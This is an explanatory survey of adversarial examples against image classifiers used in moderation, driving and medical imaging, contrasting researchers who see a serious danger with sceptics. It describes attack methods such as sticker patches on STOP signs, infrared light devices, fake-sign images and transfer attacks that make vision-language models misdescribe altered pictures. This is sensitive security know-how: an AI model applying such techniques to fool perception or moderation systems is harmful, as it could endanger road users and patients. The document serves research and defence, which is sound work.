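# Adversarial examples against content moderation, driving perception and medical imaging

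## What adversarial examples are and which systems they affect

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misreads it while a person still reads it correctly. In content moderation, people who stream pay-per-view boxing matches without a licence crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past software that looks for copies of the broadcast (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). In driving, stickers on a STOP sign kept one of four production cars tested from showing the sign to its driver (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). In medicine, a classifier that correctly labels a mole in a skin photograph as harmless can label the same mole malignant after pixel changes too slight for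 a dermatologist to see.

Researchers disagree about how often such changes work against systems in daily use and how much harm they could do, partly because they define "small change" and "successful attack" differently. Both terms therefore need a definition.

### The formal definition

An image classifier is a function f. It takes an image x, which is a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a label such as "panda". Call the correct label y. An adversarial example is a second image x′ for which

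‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The difference x′ − x is the perturbation. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of that difference, and ε is the largest size the definition allows. Norms in use include the max norm, which takes the largest change to any single number in the list, the Euclidean norm, which takes the square root of the summed squares, and a count of how many numbers have changed. Under the max norm, a faint haze over the whole picture is small and a single glaring dot is large, while the count reverses this. For some images, the perturbation can be so small that the two pictures look identical to the human eye, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes in its definition.

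The condition f(x′) ≠ y describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The two kinds of attack are equivalent for a filter with only two labels, "allow" and "block".

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates early instances of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who altered ordinary photographs almost imperceptibly until a leading image network labelled them as ostriches. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even a very simple model has this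 weakness if its input contains enough numbers.

### What counts as small

The main advantage of a norm is that it is easy to compute, but it is a poor measure of what people notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which a viewer can barely detect even though it produces a large distance between the two lists of numbers. Removing a few important edges from a picture can change what the viewer sees while keeping the distance small.

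Text has a more basic problem, because letters can't change by small amounts as pixels can. Any edit changes at least one whole character, usually visibly, and one short word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists four conditions that Morris and colleagues proposed instead of a single distance. The altered text must keep its meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, and not look suspicious. Researchers often measure the shared characters by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

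Whether a text looks suspicious depends on its readers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that a sentence that would pass in a kindergartner's homework may stand out in an academic paper, and that people who download a pirated PDF know it has been altered and do not care. Similarly, a misspelt insult in an abusive comment can be obvious as an alteration and still be understood by the person it is aimed at.

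An attacker who alters a physical object, such as a road sign, does not control the pixels in the image. A camera photographs the sign from varying distances and angles and in varying light, so the perturbation differs from frame to frame. A sticker also changes the pixels it covers so much that the max norm is useless as a limit. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore distinguish imperceptible changes across a whole image from visible changes confined to a small area. For visible changes, the sensible limits are the size of the area and whether drivers can still read the sign.

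Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by how the result must appear to a human observer rather than by its distance from the original. An *indistinguishable perturbation* must go unnoticed even when the result is seen beside the original. A *content-preserving perturbation* may be obvious as long as the content survives. The boxing stream is an example, because its viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate a crooked frame. A *non-suspicious input* only has to look genuine and need not start from a particular original. Two looser categories are inputs that only have to carry some payload, such as malware that must keep working, and inputs under no restriction.

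Under this scheme, a STOP sign with stickers is content-preserving because drivers see the stickers but can still read the sign. If a clinician is going to look at a doctored scan, the changes must also go unnoticed, because visible tampering would reveal the attack.

### A linear example

The simplest classifier shows how many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. It multiplies each of n input values x_i by a weight w_i and adds the products to get a score. A score above some threshold gives one label and a score below it gives the other. Now shift every input value by ε in the direction of its weight: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. Each product rises by ε·|w_i|, and the score therefore rises by

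ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has n = 150,528 values. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the full range. With ε = 1/255 and an average weight of 0.01, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. No value changes by more than one level, and nobody could see the difference. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a rise of 5.9 is enough to raise that probability from 5% to 95%.

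The effect is large because the picture has many values. Each one moves by the same tiny amount, but the total effect grows in proportion to their number, n. With the same weights, the score of a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 values, would move by only 0.03.

Direction matters just as much. If the one-level shifts went up or down at random, most would cancel. With all weights of size 0.01, random shifts would typically move the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the deliberate ones. This is why a model can classify noisy pictures well and still fail on adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. It got none right when the researchers chose the changes to fool it, although those digits stayed easy to read. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied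 the calculation to a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on images that people could read easily.

The arithmetic in the example proves that a linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable, but it does not extend to deep neural networks, which are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version generally fall in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Researchers disagree about why trained deep networks are also vulnerable.

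### What the attacker knows and can touch

An attacker has to know a model's weights to work out the direction of each one. An attack by someone who knows the model's internals is called a white-box attack. Outsiders rarely know the internals of a commercial product. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system and its defences against the worst case.

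In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Some services return a confidence score, which the attacker can use to check whether a change has helped, while others return only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to make to a public service that answers everyone, but hard to make to a social network that blocks rapid automated requests or to a car that has to drive past a sign each time.

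A transfer attack avoids the queries. The attacker prepares the adversarial example on one model, the surrogate, and uses it on another that the attacker cannot inspect. This can work because different models often make the same mistakes, even when trained on separate data, but success varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested altered digits made for one small model on another, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. A high error rate between two laboratory models is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a product's model.

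Researchers usually summarize such experiments with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Depending on the study, an attempt may be one comment, one frame of video or one complete drive past a sign, so a rate of 70% means something different in each case.

Attacks also differ in where the change takes place. In a digital attack, the attacker alters a file, and the model receives exactly the values the attacker chose unless the service compresses or resizes the file first. Attackers can do this to files they upload to a platform, and to medical images if they can access the files. In a physical attack, the attacker alters something in the world, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or wearing printed spectacle frames that mislead a face recognition system. The perturbation then has to remain effective despite the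 effects of the camera and the weather.

### Three kinds of system

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue, against much of the research on these attacks, that a model in use is one component of a larger system. An error by the model becomes an error by the system only if the other components let it through. The system can also fail when the model is correct. They cite an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the step that resizes an image before classification. The model correctly labelled the image it received, but resizing had turned the submitted image into a different one.

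A **moderation pipeline** typically combines three checks. Software compares uploads with a list of known banned files using perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when a file changes slightly. A classifier estimates whether new material breaks the rules. Human reviewers handle doubtful cases and those users report. A perturbation that fools the classifier may not prevent a fingerprint match, but matching only helps with files already on the list.

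Large platforms add further layers. Facebook's defence against spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, first checks whether a script is acting in place of a person, then whether the account has legitimate access, and then whether it behaves as ordinary users do. The content classifier runs after these checks, and another component then decides whether to remove the post, ban the user, require proof that the user is human, or wait. Blocked attackers usually cannot tell which layer stopped them, so they learn little from each failure.

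Human reviewers can catch only the errors that are sent to them. In July 2022, a commercial phishing-page detector in the same study examined hundreds of thousands of inputs and sent 9,174 uncertain ones to security analysts. An attack that leaves such a detector uncertain therefore reaches an analyst, but one that produces a confident wrong answer does not. Confident wrong answers are easy to find in the laboratory. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one network that misclassified 89.4% of their altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

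In a **driving pipeline**, detection finds and labels objects in each camera frame, and tracking links detections of the same object across frames. Planning decides what the car should do, and control turns that decision into steering and braking. Traffic sign recognition uses the camera to detect road signs. It may only show them to the driver, or it may feed the rest of the pipeline so that the car acts on them. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that isn't there.

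A hiding attack is less likely to succeed when the detector has many frames in which to see the sign. Suppose stickers hide a sign in 70% of frames and that frames are independent. The detector would then have a 97% chance of seeing the sign at least once in ten frames. The true figure would be lower because real frames are not independent, and a sticker that works at one distance will probably work again a moment later. Even so, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that none of the published attacks they tested made a simulated car run a STOP sign, because the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. An attack they redesigned to account for the whole car did cause violations. Having many frames can help an appearing attack, because a single false detection may be enough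 if the system stores it.

Some cars have other sensors that can expose a camera's mistake. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four lidar units (laser scanners that measure distance) and six radars on Waymo's current robotaxi system, whereas Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have no lidar. Software that makes a separate decision from each sensor's data can compare those decisions, but if it merges the data earlier, a perturbation in one sensor's data can spread into the combined picture of the scene. The extra sensors help less with road signs because, of the sensors Gupta and Passerone compare, only cameras are used to recognise signs and lights.

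A **diagnostic pipeline** is shorter. A scanner or camera produces the image, and hospital software stores it and passes it to the classifier, which returns a label or a probability. A clinician then weighs that output against the image, the patient's history and other tests. If the perturbation is invisible, it doesn't change the clinician's own reading of the image, so a disagreement with the classifier can reveal the error.

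That protection depends on how the clinic uses the tool. Software that only sorts the queue of waiting scans runs before any clinician has looked at them, so an error can delay a diagnosis. A clinician in a hurry may also accept the label without reading the image closely. Gilmer and colleagues also cite evidence that adversarial images can mislead human viewers who have little time to look.

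## The view that these attacks are a serious danger

Security researchers who regard adversarial examples as a serious danger make six claims. Nearly every tested model has the weakness. An attack prepared on one model often works on another, so a company can't protect a product by keeping its model secret. The changes can survive printing and photographing, so an attacker needs access only to something the camera will see. The materials are cheap. A misread road sign could kill someone. New defences have repeatedly failed, so manufacturers can't count on a software update to fix the problem.

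The argument depends on all of these claims, each of which counters an obvious reason not to worry. An attack that worked only on a digital file, or only for someone with a copy of the model, would threaten far fewer systems.

### The weakness is common, and attacks transfer

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that adversarial examples largely transfer between models, whether trained with the same technique or different ones. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without access to their internals.

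In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) explain why secrecy would not protect a car either. An attacker could buy or rent the same model of car, show its sign reader many images and train a surrogate model on its outputs. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an attacker who imitates the target in this way can raise the success rate with more effort, whereas one whose surrogate was trained on other data "relies somewhat on luck".

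Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, made small pixel changes to pictures to get vision-language models to describe a different picture, chosen beforehand. They prepared the changes on five open models, then asked 17 other models for a short description of each altered picture. They counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen one as at least 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the attack succeeded on 86.3% of 1,000 picture pairs for six open models, 75.0% for six commercial models, and 66.7% for five newer commercial models tested in August 2026. Among those five, the rate ranged from 55.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

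The effect also appears in consumer products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing altered pictures in their standard browser interfaces. All three described one altered photograph of a pizza as a scene with elephants. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Transfer rates depend heavily on the method and the model. Two earlier methods that Jia and colleagues tested on the same six commercial models succeeded less than 1% of the time. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success above 45% for one small model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, and around 2% for another, Phi-3.5-Vision, at every size of change tested. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series resisted transferred attacks better than GPT-4.1 models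 did.

The claim about "nearly every model" is therefore true in the sense that some attack works on almost any model some of the time. People who take the danger seriously reply that a low success rate may only mean the attack was weak. In the 2026 comparison, the best earlier method succeeded against GPT-5.4 39.0% of the time, and the new one 67.2%.

### From altered files to printed pictures and objects

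Early experiments on neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed a file directly to the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether altered images would still fool a model after being printed and photographed. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, an image classifier whose internals they knew. They printed the original and altered versions on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and ran the cropped photographs through the classifier. Each test used 102 images. The researchers held the phone roughly straight in front of the page, in normal indoor light, and took no steps to help the alterations survive printing and photography.

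With the simplest attack and the largest printed change, 16 brightness levels out of 255, the classifier's first answer was wrong for 63.6% of the photographs of altered pictures. It was also wrong for a fifth of the photographs of unaltered pictures, so the attack accounts for only part of the errors.

Subtler attacks survived less well. Kurakin and colleagues took the altered images that fooled the classifier as files and measured the share it read correctly after they were printed and photographed, which they called the *destruction rate*. For the simplest attack, the rate was 12.5% at 16 levels and 61.1% at two levels. A more refined attack was the most effective on files, leaving the classifier only 1% accurate at 16 levels, but it was the least effective on paper, with a destruction rate of 72.2%.

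The experiment assumed full knowledge of the model. As a first test of whether the attack would work on another model, Kurakin and colleagues showed some of the prints to a phone app that ran a different classifier. The app misread them too, but they did not measure how often. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with a newer phone. Printing destroyed ordinary tiny changes to the pictures, but changes designed to allow for the printer and camera survived. With the latter, the classifier in many cases got every altered picture wrong.

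A sheet of paper held square to a camera is an easy case for an attacker. Other researchers had reported that standard adversarial examples stopped working when the viewpoint changed, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that those results suggested real systems might be safe. In response, they looked for a change that works well on average over a range of simulated distances, rotations, lighting conditions and printing errors, rather than on one picture. They named the method *expectation over transformation*, "expectation" being the mathematical term for an average.

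Researchers applied 200 altered surface textures to ten digital objects in simulation, and the image classifier Inception v3 gave the wrong label they had chosen in 83.4% of views. They then made two of the objects on a commercial colour 3D printer and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled a toy turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised it in two. It labelled a baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and recognised it in ten. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

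MIT CSAIL's own account, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, exaggerated this result by describing the objects as misclassified "no matter what angle the neural network views them from". In it, Athalye said the work showed that something is broken in how neural networks work and that developers should spend much more time on defences.

The experiment answered the objection about viewpoint, at least for two small objects. But the change had to be larger to survive a wider range of conditions, and some of the alterations were noticeable. The researchers again had full access to the classifier.

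### The stop-sign experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real STOP sign. They limited their changes to its surface because an attacker can't control what stands behind a sign. In the main version, they used only black and white stickers, designed to look like the graffiti that drivers are used to seeing. They aimed to make the classifier label the sign specifically as "Speed Limit 45".

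The test had two stages. In the lab, a stationary camera photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by stage, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. They reasoned that a real car would probably also sample frames and take a majority vote, so an attack would have to succeed in most frames to matter.

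The classifier labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the lab images and 84.8% of the frames sampled from the moving car. It classified the unaltered sign correctly every time.

The researchers attacked a sign classifier they had built themselves, not one used in any car. It distinguished 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy on its test set, and they knew its internals. They left open whether the method would work without that knowledge. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign in the scene. When they cropped less precisely, the share of images given the target label fell to an average of 70%, although 90% were still mislabeled.

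Other details of the lab test limit the result. The 100% figure comes from only 15 photographs. The classifier's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%, and a system that discards uncertain readings might have ignored the lowest of these. A second sticker design, which imitated written graffiti, produced the target label in only two thirds of the lab images. However, the method also worked on a different classifier, trained mainly on German signs, which labeled a stickered STOP sign "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of lab images and 87.5% of drive-by frames.

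Later work addressed some of these limits. Sitawarin and colleagues found and cropped the sign automatically, and still reported success rates above 90% in drive-by tests of a research system. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a small re-test of the stop-sign method on a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four newer classifiers without a defence, each tested at four distances under five metres, identified the altered sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. The researchers had prepared the patches on other models, so this was a transfer attack.

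In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached an altered, printed stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the vehicle's object detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model in the vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still detected the sign because the attack was designed only for the object detector.

### Cost, harm and failed defences

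The claim that attacks are cheap refers mostly to the cost of materials and computing. The simplest attack on printed images takes a single round of calculation per picture. Athalye and colleagues describe their 3D printing as low-cost, and the stop-sign attack needed only printed stickers. These examples leave out the work of the specialists who design and test an attack. Athalye and colleagues also objected that the stop-sign method required many photographs of each object, which could be expensive or infeasible for many objects.

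These researchers are mostly concerned about harm on the road. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attacks could cause anything from a life-threatening accident to a large-scale interruption of transport services that rely on autonomous cars. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, report that their altered signs fooled the sign reader of a 2021 production car, and they also call the danger life-threatening. The parallel argument for medicine is that an attack could cause a wrong diagnosis.

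Athalye and colleagues listed twelve defences that stronger attacks had overcome. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) still describes defences without a mathematical guarantee as "routinely broken by adaptive attacks".

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers repeat these claims and put more weight on the claim that an attack can stay in place because nobody notices it or because it breaks no law. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, warn that misread signs could lead to "intolerable risks". They judge an attack by its effectiveness, repeatability, cost and stealth, and criticize earlier work for its lack of stealth. An attacker has to put a sticker up in advance and leave it in view, and drivers are likely to notice one that covers a sign's numbers or arrows.

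Some attacks do not alter real road signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but are detected as road signs by sign recognition systems. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt, and the researchers argue that this would not violate traffic regulations. In their example, a car on a highway detects a 5 km/h speed limit, brakes suddenly and is struck from behind.

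Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests and say that the attack also worked on the sign readers of two production car brands. In their driving simulations, the attack caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time. They concede that earlier physical attacks that adjusted individual pixels tended to fit the surrogate too closely, which severely limited their success on other models. The transfer rates of those earlier attacks were therefore less alarming than their white-box results.

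In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) hid their attack by using near-infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors can detect. They mounted a light-emitting device in front of a sign and could switch the effect on remotely, which might let an attacker choose which vehicle to target. They say that someone with basic knowledge of electrical engineering could build the device from low-cost parts. This challenges Ji and colleagues' view that attacks with light are costly to deploy. They tested the attack, which doesn't use the classifiers' internals, on two signs and 12 image classifiers from up to 20 metres away, and report high success rates. However, it works only at dawn or at night, and only on cameras without a filter that blocks infrared light.

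*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) argues that police may find it hard to stop an attack on number-plate readers that doesn't clearly violate existing law, which could force operators to rely on technical defences. The demonstration covered only one vehicle, one plate and one open-source reader, and the attacker had obtained the reader's code and weights.

Other papers apply the argument to driving systems built on vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls their robustness to printed patches "a major concern". In these systems, one model may both interpret the scene and help choose the car's action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) argues that a patch could therefore distort the system's understanding of the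 scene and "ultimately cause unsafe driving actions". Its experiments took place in a driving simulator.

### Measured and inferred premises

Experiments have shown that the weakness is widespread, that attacks can transfer between models, that altered objects can fool a model through a camera, and that many defences fail. The measured rates apply to the systems and tasks in each study, which were often research classifiers or requests to describe a picture. Applying the same rates to a platform's upload filter or a hospital's software is an inference.

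The claim that these attacks are cheap is only partly based on measured costs. The low prices of printing and parts are easy to establish, but the cost of developing an attack that works reliably on a particular product is an estimate.

The grave harm attributed to these attacks is inferred. Predicting a crash from a misread sign requires assuming that the car acts on the camera's reading, that neither the driver nor another part of the system corrects the mistake, and that other road users can't avoid the car. The simulated emergency stops support the first assumption for one kind of attack, but do not show how often a collision would follow.

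The claim that a single attack can have all the required properties at once is also an inference. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a real object but had full access to the classifier. The 2026 tests on commercial vision-language models required no access to the targets but used altered files. The tests on production cars' sign readers come closest, since the attackers altered physical objects without knowing the systems' internals.

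## The view that these attacks matter little outside the laboratory

Sceptics accept most of the laboratory results but doubt that anyone with something to gain would attack a working system this way, because easier methods usually get the same result. They also point out that the usual defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company that adopts one accepts more everyday errors even if no attack ever comes.

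### Why would an attacker keep the change small?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that in nearly all of them the attacker had to start from an example someone else had picked and change it by no more than ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and could not find a convincing one. They grant that subtlety can help, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change work can make an obvious one instead.

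The main example for this view is the STOP sign. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car's designers therefore have to deal with missing and false signs whether or not anyone attacks.

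On this view, other popular examples are no more convincing. A driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only ensures that a person will look at the photograph, and would do better to hide the plate from both people and software. If a forger tricks a bank's software into reading a larger amount on a cheque, the bank will reverse the payment once a teller looks at the image. At a guarded entrance, a good disguise works better than patterned glasses because it fools the guard as well as the face recognition system.

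These comparisons apply best to attackers who don't mind attracting attention. A knocked-over STOP sign endangers every driver, and someone is likely to report it. Somebody who wants automated cars in particular to fail has reason to use stickers instead, because a stickered sign that people still obey can stay in place and affects only cars that rely on reading it.

In an even simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every model that makes any errors is open to it, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes it easier. They also took the best defence then known against small changes to a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it on larger changes by drawing a line across each digit in a random direction. People could still read the digits, but it took a median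 of six queries to find an error. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer's essay, concludes that a company should first plan for "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 review, disagreed with part of its argument. In his view, the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less for security than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them on other models. Calculated perturbations can meet all three conditions.

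Both sides of that disagreement accept that attacks happen. Gilmer and colleagues name spam, malware and pirated streams as real and widespread examples, but they argue that research on tiny perturbations does little to stop such attacks.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, looked for signs that criminals use the methods that researchers study. These methods usually use the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each input value to increase the model's error. In the linear example, the weights give this information.

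They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms caused by AI systems in use. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In his slides on the study, Apruzzese (2023) says the group found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

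The researchers then studied the commercial phishing detector, whose 9,174 uncertain cases from July 2022 had gone to security analysts. Phishing pages imitate a company's website, often to steal passwords, and this detector compares logos and other visual features. Two of the researchers had to review 4,600 of the uncertain pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest confused the detector only because they were unfamiliar, for example because a company had a new logo.

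Simple tricks could explain all 100 pages. The phishers had restyled the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these, which don't require computing a gradient, against text-recognition software for decades.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't tell from a finished page how its maker designed it, and that they could only be certain by asking the attacker. The sample also contained only pages the detector was unsure about, so it leaves out the most successful attacks.

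The result also depends on what counts as an adversarial example. A phishing page with a blurred logo fits the broad definition. The study found many attempts to fool a model, but no sign that attackers had calculated their changes.

A contest held in 2021 helps explain why attackers might prefer simple tricks. The organisers asked contestants to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass each page, without changing how it looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The organisers broke ties in favour of the team that had made fewer queries, a common measure of effort in research papers. The winners made 320 queries, the third-placed team 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982.

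A ranking by human effort would have been different. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished after 12 days, while the two winners took all 42 days of the contest. The winners had planned to build a surrogate model, but dropped the idea because it would have needed too many queries, and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated its attempts and needed little human labour. Elapsed time is only a rough measure of effort, since the winners spent part of the contest waiting to see how their rivals did. Even so, someone who has to pay for labour but not for queries would probably not choose the winning method.

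Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022, in a comment quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, that calculating the perturbation is easy compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. He saw no reason to prioritise this kind of attack, since plenty of simpler ones already got past detectors. His argument would be weaker if such tools became much easier to build.

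*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers software that detects intruders in computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. But attackers can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

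### How much access outsiders have

Laboratory attacks also depend on access that outsiders may lack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI systems what someone outside the company could see or do. Of the respondents, 9.2% worked in the car industry and 15.5% in healthcare.

Only 4.1% of participants described a system that outsiders could attack with white-box methods, and 34.6% described one open to black-box attacks. 48.1% said that outsiders could not query the model at all.

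Grosse and colleagues compared how many queries participants allowed with how many published black-box attacks need. The attacks in eight of the 11 papers they considered needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit.

This comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. In total, 24.1% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, which would be enough for such an attack, and another 19.1% did not answer the question. Query limits also matter less for a camera on a public road, which photographs whatever people put in front of it.

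Grosse and colleagues only partly agree with the sceptics. They say researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favour, but conclude that all six types of attack they studied, including adversarial examples, are possible in practice and need countermeasures.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

A robust model is designed to resist adversarial examples. Developers often make one through adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need such a model. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

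Their cost model compares the errors that the two models would make. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are adversarial. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model handles adversarial inputs as well as any others, and that all errors cost the same. The error rates are then

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

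robust model: 1 − A + z

The two are equal when z = A·p. A robust model pays only if it loses less accuracy than that.

If 1% of inputs are adversarial, then out of 10,000 inputs an ordinary model with 95% accuracy gets 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones wrong and all 100 adversarial ones, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model makes the same number of errors if its accuracy is 94.05%, so it is worth having only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

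Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an earlier calculation of the same kind by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. In it, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was never the best choice.

The conclusion changes if errors have different costs. Raff and colleagues give the example of a lender whose software wrongly approves a loan. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, or a court may force repayment, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. They accept that an adversarial error could cost orders of magnitude more and that this could make a robust model worthwhile. Simple algebra on their model, which they do not carry out in this form, shows how much difference it makes. If an adversarial error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even loss of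 accuracy is

z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p).

With r = 10 and the other figures unchanged, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points of accuracy, down to 86.3%, and still break even. With r = 100, it can lose almost 48 points. When attacks are rare, the result depends mainly on the product of r and p. If only one input in 10,000 is adversarial but each such error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the permitted loss is 0.94 points, almost the same as in the original example. A rare attack with serious consequences can therefore justify as large a loss of accuracy as a common one with minor consequences. The 1% in the example is an illustration, and the strength of the case against robust models depends on how reliable the estimates of p and r are for a particular product.

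Other assumptions favour the robust model. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. If adversarial inputs fooled the ordinary model a third of the time and all errors counted equally, the permitted loss would fall from 0.95 points to about 0.28. Real robust models also fail against some attacks, which further reduces their value.

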